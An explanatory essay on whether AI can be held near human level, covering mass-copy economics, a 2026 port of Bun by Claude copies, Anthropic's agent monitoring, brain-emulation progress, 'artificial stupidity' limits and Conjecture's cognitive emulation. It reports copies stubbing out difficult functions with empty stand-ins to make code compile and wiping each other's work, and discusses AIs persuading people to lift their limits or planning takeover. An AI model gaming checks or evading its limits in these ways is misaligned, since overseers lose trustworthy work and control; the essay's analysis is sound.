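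Running a mind faster does not speed up its physical experiments. If cells take three weeks to grow, a biologist running at ten times human speed experiences a thirty-week wait, and more copies of her help only if there are more laboratories. If a ten-year project includes one year of such waiting, a tenfold speedup cuts the other nine years to 0.9, so the whole project takes 1.9 years. With a thousandfold speedup, it would still take slightly more than one year. Shulman similarly noted in a 2012 paper that fast emulations might have to wait for other computer programs to run.

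Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten and their weaknesses are unrelated, together they will miss only one in a hundred. If the reviewers are copies with identical blind spots, together they will still miss one in ten, even if there are a thousand of them.

Finally, people may want to check the work. If they need one hour to review every twenty hours of it, the 10,000 person-years would occupy 500 full-time reviewers, and a company with only fifty could use just a tenth of what its copies produced. But this limit holds only while people insist on human review. Human-level software can review work as well as a person can, so the owner would face constant pressure to let it.

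### Evidence from 2026

Companies already run AI systems in large numbers, so we can see how far copying and coordination go in practice. Today's systems are not copies of people, though, and their abilities are much more uneven than a person's.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate Bun into the programming language Rust. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. It contained 535,496 lines. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one copy wrote or repaired code, two more looked for faults and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies were working at once. The job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing, with one engineer supervising. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year.

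If he is right, the project moved at roughly the pace of a hundred engineers. Much of that pace came from the number of copies rather than the speed of any one copy, as the theory predicts.

But the copies did not coordinate by themselves. About two minutes into the main run, they were shelving and wiping out one another's unfinished changes, and Sumner had to forbid the commands they used to do it. When he asked for code that would compile, some copies replaced the difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Copies also tended to favour accepting code they had written, so he had fresh copies review it, showing them only the changes. As Hanson would have expected, identical minds in different positions got in each other's way until somebody organised them.

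The reviewers still missed nineteen known faults, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Shared blind spots would produce that pattern, but so would faults that are hard for any reviewer to spot. Human reviewers might have missed the same lines, and the automatic tests missed them too.

The new version is in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 of its files in the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and no human team did the same job for comparison. People are also more likely to report successes than failures. The task suited copies unusually well, because the old program already defined what the new one should do, and a million automatic checks could test whether it did. The port shows that one person can direct this much work at least once, under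 good conditions.

Anthropic's operations are far larger. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's statement that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks independently) were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. Software does most of the monitoring. One system checks the agents' actions in advance, and a second flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

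The count of 30,000 agents doesn't measure what they achieve. Some may be waiting for another program or repeating a failed attempt, so they shouldn't be equated with 30,000 employees. Anthropic also says that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, though no measured area is fully autonomous. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company based this estimate on its own work records, including Slack messages. Outsiders can't check either number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

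The best independent evidence points the other way. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before. Their commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180 percent. But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50 percent, and finished releases by 30 percent.

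Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, combine it and decide that it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

Y = ((X⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

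where X is the work that AI speeds up, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Raising X to 2.8 raises output by 24 percent. Raising it to infinity raises output by 26 percent. If people kept their present role, a company could add copies forever and gain almost nothing after the first few.

Customers are another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either the extra apps were poor or people hadn't yet found them.

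The study measures quality only indirectly, leaves out software that firms build for internal use, and offers little evidence about the model Sumner used, because it appeared in the same month as the Bun port. More importantly, it measures work in which people do the later stages. Sumner had automated nearly all of those stages, and his project took about a thirtieth of the time he estimated three engineers would need. The two findings are consistent if human review and judgement are what limit AI output today. In that case, the limit will weaken as AI gets closer to human level, because an AI that matches people at judgement can take over that work too.

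### What a limit would have to cover

Limiting every AI to the ability of a good engineer would probably not have prevented the Bun port. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts major changes in the world even if AI capabilities were frozen at today's level, because a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. Anthropic sells AI, but there is some independent reason to believe the prediction, since many copies of a model can work at once. A limit meant to keep AI's total power near human level would have to restrict the number of copies and their speed as well as the ability of each.

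A restriction would have to limit the number of copies and their speed together, since 10,000 copies at ordinary speed do as much work as 1,000 at ten times the speed. Aguirre's cap on computation, like Trazzi and Yampolskiy's, would do this only if it covered all of an owner's machines combined. Even then, the cap would become less restrictive over time as programmers found ways to run each copy with less computation.

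Shulman considered limiting the number of copies directly. A government could staff its police with copies of one trusted emulation, perhaps one for every resident, and have them enforce rules on copying and on experiments with emulations. Rival states could send joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side, and reset the inspectors regularly so that they could not bring secrets home. He acknowledged that the same police could maintain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". One copy per resident worldwide would also mean making several billion copies, which conflicts with the aim of limiting their number.

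The limit would also have to cover AI research. A modest number of human-level researchers could design a system well above human level, and the limit would then hold only if nobody ran it. Anthropic describes an experiment where a group of its agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible performance, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the experiment is some way from AI designing its successor.

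Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a limit on recursive self-improvement. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company wants a verifiable way for AI developers in several countries to slow down or pause together. Either would need a definition of AI research, which is difficult to write because work that looks like ordinary software maintenance can contribute to AI research. For example, translating Bun, which Claude Code runs on, from one programming language to another made Claude Code start 10 percent faster on Linux, and Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to build the next Claude.

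## How close brain emulation is

A rule that allowed only uploads would in effect ban all general AI until someone made an upload. In 1986, biologists published the first wiring map of a whole nervous system, that of a millimetre-long worm with 300 neurons. Forty years later, no one has convincingly emulated the worm. The tools have improved enormously, though, and in March 2026 a company announced that it had uploaded a fly.

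### From a brain to a program

Making an upload takes three steps. Technicians first scan the brain, which at present means preserving it chemically after death, cutting it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another) and estimates how each part behaves. Finally, a computer simulates all the parts together, along with a body and surroundings for the mind to sense and act on.

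How hard it is to emulate a brain depends on how much detail matters. A programmer can emulate an old computer without modelling the currents in its chips, because the currents affect a program only through the ones and zeros they represent. Sandberg and Bostrom assume the brain has a similar cut-off, below which a simple summary can replace the details, and accept that emulation is infeasible without one. They list eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics. Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop behind their roadmap expected the cut-off to lie between levels 4 and 6, although two thought the first emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9.

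| Level | What the model adds | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | When $1 billion buys the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2008 to 2023 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2022 to 2049 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2033 to 2068 |
| 8 | Proteins and the states of their complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2041 to 2081 |
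| 10 | Positions of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2100 to 2182 |

The earlier date in each row comes from extending the trend in supercomputers as it stood in 2008, and the later date from extending the trend in ordinary computers. Other writers usually quote the roadmap's requirement as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second. The roadmap does give those figures, but the lowest should be 10¹⁹, because its inputs are 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations for each and a thousand updates a second. The tenfold difference hardly matters, since estimates of the brain's computing power run from 10¹² to 10²⁸, according to AI Impacts (2015).

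The slower trend has held up much better. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022. Under the faster trend, a billion dollars would have bought 10²² by then. If the slower trend continues, it only just supports the roadmap's main conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. However, AI chips do less precise arithmetic far more cheaply, and an emulation might tolerate the lower precision.

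The hardware to simulate a human brain already exists if the neurons are modelled simply enough. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, all 86 billion would require at most about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and their memory would fit on between 4,500 and 9,000 of the largest AI chips of 2025. The big AI companies own many times that number. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main obstacles. According to the 2025 report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the main barrier is now a shortage of good experimental data.

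### What laboratories have mapped

The map of the worm's neural connections, or connectome, took fifteen years to make. Researchers traced neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed photographs, at an estimated cost of $16,500 per neuron in today's money. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons.

A map of a male fly followed in the journal Cell on 3 September 2026. It covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) and keeps the connections through the neck intact, so researchers can trace a command from the brain to the body. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026) that the work took ten years and required 44 person-years of correcting the software's tracing by hand.

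No one has densely mapped more than a small fraction of a mammal's brain. The MICrONS project's 2025 map covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, or about 0.2 percent of its brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and software found 523 million synapses in it. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons among the sample's roughly 16,000.

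A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the female fly's. Human proofreaders working at the pace of the male fly project, about 3,800 neurons per person-year, would need more than 20 million person-years to proofread a human brain. Mammal neurons are also longer and more tangled than a fly's.

AI has helped most clearly with brain mapping. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading the map another $7 billion to $21 billion, as Schons recounts in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have since cut key tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, which lowers the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. If that holds for a whole brain, a mouse map would cost well under a billion dollars. Storing the images would still be a problem. At a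 resolution of ten nanometres, images of a mouse brain take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes) and those of a human brain more than two thousand times as much, though new compression methods can shrink such data up to 128-fold.

### The uploaded fly

The 2024 map allowed Philip Shiu and his colleagues to simulate a fly's brain using very little besides its wiring. In their model, known as leaky integrate-and-fire, a single number V stands for a neuron's voltage above its resting level, and it changes according to

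τ dV/dt = −V + I

where I is the input from other neurons and τ sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, V resets, and the neurons downstream receive a push up or down in proportion to the number of synapses that connect them. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, credit whole-brain models of the fly with successful predictions about the circuits for feeding and grooming. That is impressive for such a crude model, and it shows how much the wiring alone determines.

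Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that Shiu later joined, attached this model to a simulated body. On 8 March 2026, its chief executive announced the result as an upload. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" from four ingredients: the graph of connections, their strengths estimated from synapse counts, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the firing rule above. None of these changes with experience, so the simulated fly could not learn. The 91% figure is also hard to interpret without a list of the behaviours and a rule for scoring them.

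The announcement drew millions of views, but neuroscientists responded coolly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model covered 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, but its brain was essentially the one Shiu's team had published in 2024, and Eon had not released the new part, which linked the brain to the body. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, critics asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord, and whether the simulation reproduced a known sign of working memory, a bump of activity that tracks the direction of the fly's head. Eon then published an account of how it had combined existing models.

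The most telling reply came from Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington, which attached a simulation based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained it until it could move the body. Brunton called the result a "digital sphinx", and told the magazine The Transmitter, in *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, that people need to be "really careful in interpreting this kind of work". If training can make a model of a worm's nervous system move a simulated fly body, a video of a moving fly is very weak evidence that the brain model controlling it works like a fly's. The experiment shows that Eon needed better evidence, though it doesn't prove that Eon's brain model is wrong.

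The same thing happened on a larger scale after the male map came out. Within two days, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put the fly into the game Minecraft, and others soon had it playing Doom. 新智元 took Smith's project as a sign that whole brain emulation was coming within reach of individuals. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault disagreed. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The one in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber barely used what the fly saw, and its maker said that it had learned a single track and couldn't play others.

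### What a wiring map leaves out

Electron microscope images show where neurons touch, but they reveal little about which chemicals a synapse uses, which receptors receive them or which ion channels a neuron has. These properties determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Shiu's predictions suggest that synapse counts are a reasonable stand-in for this strength, but two circuits with identical wiring can still behave differently.

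Neurons also signal to one another without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to their targets. These chemicals include small proteins called neuropeptides, of which the worm alone has over 300. Researchers used light to activate the worm's neurons one by one and measured responses across 23,433 pairs. They found that signals often didn't travel as the map of its synapses predicted, because of these chemicals. According to Barry Bentley in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a synapse connects only about 1 percent of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity is correlated. Some of the other pairs are presumably linked through a chain of neurons or share a common input, so 1 percent exaggerates how much the map misses, but the map should work better for the worm than for any other animal.

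Another speaker, Renaud Jolivet, complained that the meeting had ignored glia, the non-neuronal cells that make up about 80 percent of the cells in the cortex. Glia may contribute to computation, but nobody has good models of how. A scan also records the brain's connections only as they were at the moment of death. Because a brain changes its connections as it learns, an emulation needs the rules for those changes too.

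Researchers could in principle work out most of these things by adjusting a model until its activity matches recordings of a living brain, but the recordings are very poor. No one has captured the activity of more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts reach about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm. One of the largest worm datasets covers about 60 animals for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two frames a second. In mice, the record is around a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent of the brain. Recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, going from a million neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain would take about seventy years. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits on recording inside living tissue to interfere before then.

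Researchers can map mammal brains but cannot fully record their activity. One proposed workaround is to record and map the same individual worms, fish and flies as completely as possible, learn from them how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then apply those rules to mammals. Expansion microscopy, in which technicians chemically swell the tissue and label its proteins before imaging it, might provide the chemical data. The plan is sensible, but it depends on the rules carrying over from a fly to a person, and testing that would require the kind of human recordings the plan is meant to replace.

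### Telling a faithful copy from a good imitation

Conversation alone is a weak test of whether a system is a real emulation, particularly now that language models are so good at it. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might capture the writer's style and opinions well enough to fool a friend, but if the friend asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. A real emulation would remember the event or report that it could not.

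A better test compares the emulation's internal activity with that of the original brain. Researchers can hold back some recordings of the original and see whether the emulation predicts them, or they can silence a few neurons in both and compare the effects. Silencing neurons is more informative, because a model that has only learned typical patterns is likely to fail under unusual conditions. An exact match isn't a reasonable standard, since brains are noisy and even the original would not do the same thing twice. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done.

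They also set a separate standard for copying an individual: the emulation must resemble its original more than it resembles any other brain. One could test this by training two flies to avoid different smells, scanning both and seeing which smell each copy avoids. A good model of flies in general would fail this test. A group at the Oxford workshop proposed a similar project, in which researchers would find the simplest set of neurons that holds a memory, upload it and check that the memory had survived. They estimated that it would cost between $550,000 and about $1 million. The field still lacks agreed success criteria and measurements, which the foundation Carboncopies called for after Eon's announcement. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten dimensions, none did well on all of them.

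An emulation of a person would be much harder to check than an emulation of a fly. The scan destroys the brain, so all the comparison data must be collected before death, and recording single neurons throughout a living human brain may never be possible. The main evidence that a human emulation was faithful would be its behaviour, the opinions of people who had known the original, and the method's success in animals, none of which is a good test of whether the person's conscience survived.

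### Dates, costs and the pace of AI

According to the 2025 summary, emulating animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, should be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars at most. A mouse project would cost more than $1 billion. A human one would cost more than $10 billion and need an international coalition on the scale of CERN, "in about a decade or more". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human emulation "likely a few decades away". The institute contributed to the 2025 report, so the two forecasts aren't independent.

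Mapping a human brain might alone cost more than $10 billion. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, and at that price a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The summary projects that the price will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would still bring the total to $86 billion. Human neurons would probably cost more to reconstruct than those of a fish larva because they are far bigger.

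People at companies in the field have made more optimistic forecasts. Eon plans to emulate a mouse by 2028, though nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and the Wellcome estimate was that imaging alone would take twenty electron microscopes about five years. At the Oxford workshop in 2023, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome argued that a human upload was possible within five years, or by 2028. He thought that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million, and that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could learn the brain's structure as they had learned language.

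The workshop's organisers asked whether a concerted effort could speed up brain emulation enough to matter for AI safety. David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, outlined a plan for AI arriving within ten years. He would expand the tissue and label its receptors, learn what the labels mean by experimenting on slices of human brain and on organoids (small lumps of neural tissue grown in a dish), and use AI to fill in the remaining parameters. Logan Collins thought a single X-ray beamline could image an expanded human brain in about a year, though tracing the neurons might require finer images, which would take longer.

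The cheapest proposal, at about $10 million, used little neuroscience. A group would film and record a mouse for its whole life, train a neural network to behave as it did, and then scan the brain to check that the network was equivalent. They would also give the two-year-old mouse and its virtual twin new tasks and compare the results. Such a "lo-fi" upload could arrive much sooner than a faithful one, but it has the same weakness as the model of the diary, because two brains that behave alike for a lifetime in a cage can still behave differently outside it. Zanichelli, who also spoke, doubted that either static maps or recordings through brain implants could yield a detailed human copy. The participants voted development grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 to their favourite projects.

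AI has moved much faster than brain emulation. In the ten years a team spent mapping one male fly, language models went from barely existing to leading a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's own estimate. A student put the fly into Minecraft with help from an AI that was already much closer to a general mind than the fly was. Lisa Thiergart told the workshop that she had shortened her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Even if it takes three times as long as she expects, dangerous AI would arrive before most forecast dates for human emulation.

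AI has already made proofreading affordable, and it might speed up brain emulation further by designing better microscopes or finding the rules that link a neuron's structure to its behaviour. But it can't supply recordings that nobody has made, and animals still have to grow, learn and be scanned in ordinary time. An AI good enough to finish brain emulation within a few years would probably be at or above the level at which people wanted to stop. Using AI to finish emulation makes more sense if AI is held near human ability, because it could then work on the problem for as long as the limit lasted. But the limit would have to last for decades, and if it restricted computing power tightly enough, it might forbid the emulation as well.

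Jacob Cannell raised an economic obstacle at the same workshop. Companies would use uploads as workers only if scanning and running an upload costs no more than building and running an AI that does the same job. That becomes harder to achieve as AI gets cheaper. A government could still pay for uploads as a safety measure, but it should not expect the market to do so.

### Whether partial success does harm

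The roadmap lists the usefulness of partial results for AI as one of the benefits of emulation research. Some people who worry about AI now think this is the best reason not to do the research.

One objection to emulation research is that AI companies could use its partial results long before anyone can copy a whole person. A brain has many parts that are hard to copy, and progress on each is gradual. Researchers will first learn to copy some of what makes a brain capable, such as the rules by which neurons learn, and AI companies are better equipped than neuroscientists to exploit those pieces. The human values that were the reason for wanting an upload come only when nearly everything works. Most projects never finish, and on this view emulation research does harm until it is almost finished.

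To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose that a completed upload would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and that a partial success would raise it by 3 points by speeding up brain-like AI. A project with a 60 percent chance of partial success would then reduce the risk overall only if it had more than a 9 percent chance of finishing in time. Someone who accepts the forecasts above would put that chance well below 9 percent. Someone who thinks partial results are nearly useless to AI developers would set the threshold much lower.

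AI has reached its present level while borrowing little from recent neuroscience, which gives some support to the view that brain research may have little to add. Critics answer that neuroscience has offered little because it is still at an early stage, and that it would offer more as emulation came close. They have a point about learning in particular, since a child learns to talk from far less language than any large model needs. Discovering how the brain does this could matter a great deal to AI even now.

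Another reply distinguishes mapping the brain's wiring from studying how it learns. A wiring map is a huge table of connections, and it doesn't by itself reveal how the brain learns. Byrnes thinks the brain's learning algorithms are what would make brain-like AI dangerous, but he still favours mapping connections. The distinction is useful, but building a working upload requires more than a map. Researchers must either discover how neurons learn or fill the gap by training, and training makes the system more capable without making it more human. The lo-fi routes are therefore the most worrying on this count, although they are the only ones that might be fast enough.

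Defenders also suggest doing the work in secret, and Thiergart told the workshop that keeping technical insights confidential was important. But emulation would need hundreds of specialists for many years, and those who change jobs could take what they know with them. Even learning that something is possible helps a rival who had doubted it. A stronger reply is that others are already looking for the brain's core algorithm. The company Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million to collect brain data and find it. If Flourish succeeds first, an emulation project would give away little that was still secret, but if it fails, the emulation project might reveal the algorithm.

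Foresight Institute noted that earlier discussions had reached no consensus on whether emulation research speeds up other AI, and no experiment could settle the question in advance. The question still affects how a government should write an uploads-only rule. Such a rule would redirect the money and talent now going into AI towards brain research, and the first useful products would be partial copies. If the rule defined "human-derived" loosely, companies could sell those copies legally and would have little reason to go on to emulate a whole person.

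## Building AI that stays within human abilities

A developer who doesn't want to wait decades for uploads could build AI by ordinary methods and try to keep it within human abilities. They could add limits to a system that would otherwise exceed people, or train a system on human behaviour and hope that it also acquires human limits. The case for adding limits is based only on argument. Researchers have trained models on human behaviour several times, mostly in chess and psychology, and those models acquired some human limits but not others.

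### Artificial stupidity

Programmers have long made machines worse on purpose. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, and he expected the machine to get some sums wrong so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away. Video-game designers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot. In 2018, Google had its telephone assistant say "uh" while it booked an appointment. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed doing the same for safety, reasoning that people could lose control of a superintelligence but not of a machine less able than themselves.

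Their first limit is on storage. They estimate that a brain has about 5 × 10¹⁴ connections, so if each one stores one bit, the brain holds roughly 60 terabytes. They would allow a machine far less, because software may store knowledge more compactly than a brain. They mention Turing's figure of 10⁷ bits, little more than a megabyte, and consider anything above ten gigabytes unsafe. English Wikipedia compresses to about 12 gigabytes, and they argue that a machine with permanent access to all of it would be superintelligent in quality.

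That argument is weak, because carrying Wikipedia on a phone doesn't make a person superintelligent. Storage is also a poor guide to ability. A language model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fits into eight gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and can write passably in more languages than most people speak.

The limit on working memory has a firmer basis. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would give the machine a long-term memory that is slow to write to but quick to read, and a short-term memory that holds only two or three pointers to items in long-term memory. A machine built like this would lose track of a long multiplication, as people do when they work in their heads. But it could get around the limit by writing to any file it was free to change, as people do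 with pencil and paper.

To limit speed, they would make the machine wait about 100 milliseconds before it recognised a complex image, and take longer over harder choices. Psychologists have found that the time people need to choose grows in proportion to the uncertainty among the options, a relation known as Hick's law:

T = b × H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i and b is a constant. Two equally likely options give H = 1 and eight give H = 3, so choosing among eight takes three times as long. They saw that their cap on operations per second would not be enough by itself, because the brain's methods may not be the most efficient. A machine with better algorithms could do more than a person with the same number of operations.

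Trazzi and Yampolskiy would also copy some of the systematic errors in human judgement into an AI. They think an AI with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, would fail to plan a takeover. Status quo bias would make it prefer to leave things alone. The spotlight effect, which leads people to overestimate how many others are watching them, would make it behave well even when nobody was watching. But people with all these biases have carried out successful coups. Whether a bias helps can also depend on the circumstances. The bandwagon effect, for example, would give the AI the values of the group around it, which helps only if the group is decent. They acknowledge that a biased AI may act irrationally, and they advise caution.

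None of these limits would last if the AI could remove them. Proponents suggest forbidding it to rewrite its own code, or encrypting the code, and argue that an AI of merely human ability could not persuade people to change the code for it. This is too optimistic, because fraudsters of ordinary intelligence talk people out of their savings every day. An employee who would profit from a more capable machine may also need little persuading.

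An exact limit would be extremely hard to write. The general form of the Turing test, in which a machine must give human-like answers to any question, is AI-complete, which means that a machine that passed it could be used to solve every other problem people can solve, by putting each problem to it as a question. A machine could pass the test by consulting a complete description of human limits, including which questions a person can answer in a given time and which answers they would probably give, so writing that description must be at least as hard as passing the test. Developers would need an AI with a very deep understanding of people to hold another AI exactly to human level. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore settle for rough limits on particular abilities.

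The paper admits that rough limits on hardware do not limit the quality of a machine's thinking. A chess master and a beginner have brains of about the same size and speed, but the master sees things that the beginner misses. The hope is to deal with this by imitating the brain's structure in neural networks, so that human figures for memory and speed are meaningful for a machine, and by assuming further limits in software. The paper lists among its weaknesses that a different kind of AI might succeed first, and that a machine so heavily constrained might not be generally intelligent. The first has largely happened, since language models borrow little from the brain's layout.

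A machine held to human level in everything would also be hard to sell. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a customer who asks such a machine to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. It fails at both, and its makers explain that most people would fail too. A pocket calculator gives 289,421, so any sensible developer would add one, and the machine would then be far above people at arithmetic. The same goes for spelling, filing and looking things up. In practice, developers would have to decide which abilities are dangerous and limit only those.

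Another argument is that intelligence is the wrong thing to limit. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) compares artificial stupidity with a rival approach called "eternal creativity", which divides minds by whether they can consciously create and understand explanations. It holds that people can do this but no existing AI can. On this view, a machine with this ability would be uncontrollable even at average intelligence, because nobody can predict knowledge that doesn't exist yet, and it would deserve the same rights as a person. Developers of all other AI, under this approach, should enhance its abilities rather than restrict them. But societies already cope with billions of unpredictable people, partly because no one person is vastly more capable than the rest. Limiting the intelligence of machines would preserve that condition even if each machine remained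 unpredictable.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture focused on how a system thinks rather than how much hardware it uses. In February 2023, it announced that its AI should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A conventional chess engine wins by examining millions of positions a second, whereas a person recognises a familiar pattern, considers a few promising moves and checks a line or two. A program that took only those human steps would play roughly as well as a person, and when it lost, a person could see why. If its designers knew all the steps it could take, they could also estimate in advance how good it might become.

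Conjecture listed five properties that the finished system should have. Its parts would be understandable pieces of software and machine learning. It would contain little of what Conjecture calls "Magic", meaning computation that works for reasons nobody knows, so that designers could still put limits on what it might do. They would understand it well enough to be sure that its behaviour and abilities would not suddenly change. It would stay within a roughly human range of ability and, when in doubt, fail in the ways people fail. A careful user could set it to work on many different problems without it drifting into dangerous behaviour. Conjecture also proposed a test for any claim to have built such a system, which is that it should be able to replace the people in any organisation without drastically changing how the organisation behaves.

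Conjecture wanted people to be able to trust its machine because they could read how it worked, whereas those who trust an upload trust the copying, since the upload itself is a black box. It didn't need the machine's inner workings to resemble neurons, as long as the machine reproduced the steps of human thought. It also expected to leave out most emotions, values and desires, which it thought had little to do with being able to take on different tasks.

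The last point fits badly with another of the company's aims, that the systems should be as safe as humans and for the same reasons. People refrain from harming one another partly because they feel sympathy, shame and fear of punishment. A system that reasons like a person but feels none of these would lack much of what makes people safe, and knowing how people behave would be a poor guide to how it would behave. Conjecture would presumably reply that a system with no desires of its own has no motive to do harm. That may be true, but it is a separate argument, and it makes the system's safety depend on whoever gives it instructions.

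In July 2023, Conjecture described how such a system might work. Developers would break human work down into explicit steps and build a small module for each, using language models sparingly and training them for specific tasks. A person would stay involved and could read and correct each step. The company would avoid ever-larger models, autonomous agents and any training that shapes a system's whole behaviour at once. It said this would trade the risk of an AI with bad aims for the risk of a person misusing a good one. It had already conceded in February that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster.

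The most common complaint was that Conjecture hadn't explained how to do any of this. It withheld the technical details because it thought other developers were racing towards dangerous AI. That position is consistent, but it leaves outsiders nothing to check. There is also reason to doubt that the details exist. Strong chess players can't fully explain their own play, since much of their skill is a sense of which moves look right, acquired over thousands of games. Conjecture counts a lot of human intuition as Magic. A system without intuition would probably play badly, and one that kept it would have a central part that people couldn't read.

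Another objection is that the method would lose to its rivals, and Conjecture itself supplied the best evidence for this. It compared its approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 after years of specialised human work, and ordinary AI development to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and became far stronger. Conjecture accepted that its own path to general AI was slower and thought the added safety justified the delay, but customers choosing between the two products might disagree.

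Keeping systems at human level also makes it difficult to achieve the proposal's purpose, which was to use them to solve the harder problem of making superintelligence safe. One such system working at human speed does only what a company could get by hiring someone. A thousand of them running a hundred times faster might make real progress, but the group would no longer be at human level, and understanding each member's reasoning would not be enough to understand the group.

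### What Conjecture built

Conjecture's co-founders returned to the idea nearly two years later in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), which set out five phases of work, ending with cognitive emulation. The first was Tactics, an online platform that lets programmers publish a small AI program without managing servers. The second was CTAC, a programming language that combines ordinary code with requests to a language model, which they called an early proof of concept. The third phase would combine many simple programs into large systems, and the fourth would teach the underlying models harder skills in a controlled way. They said they had already done a fair amount of work on the fourth and fifth phases, but left the question of what human cognition is and how to achieve it "for another day".

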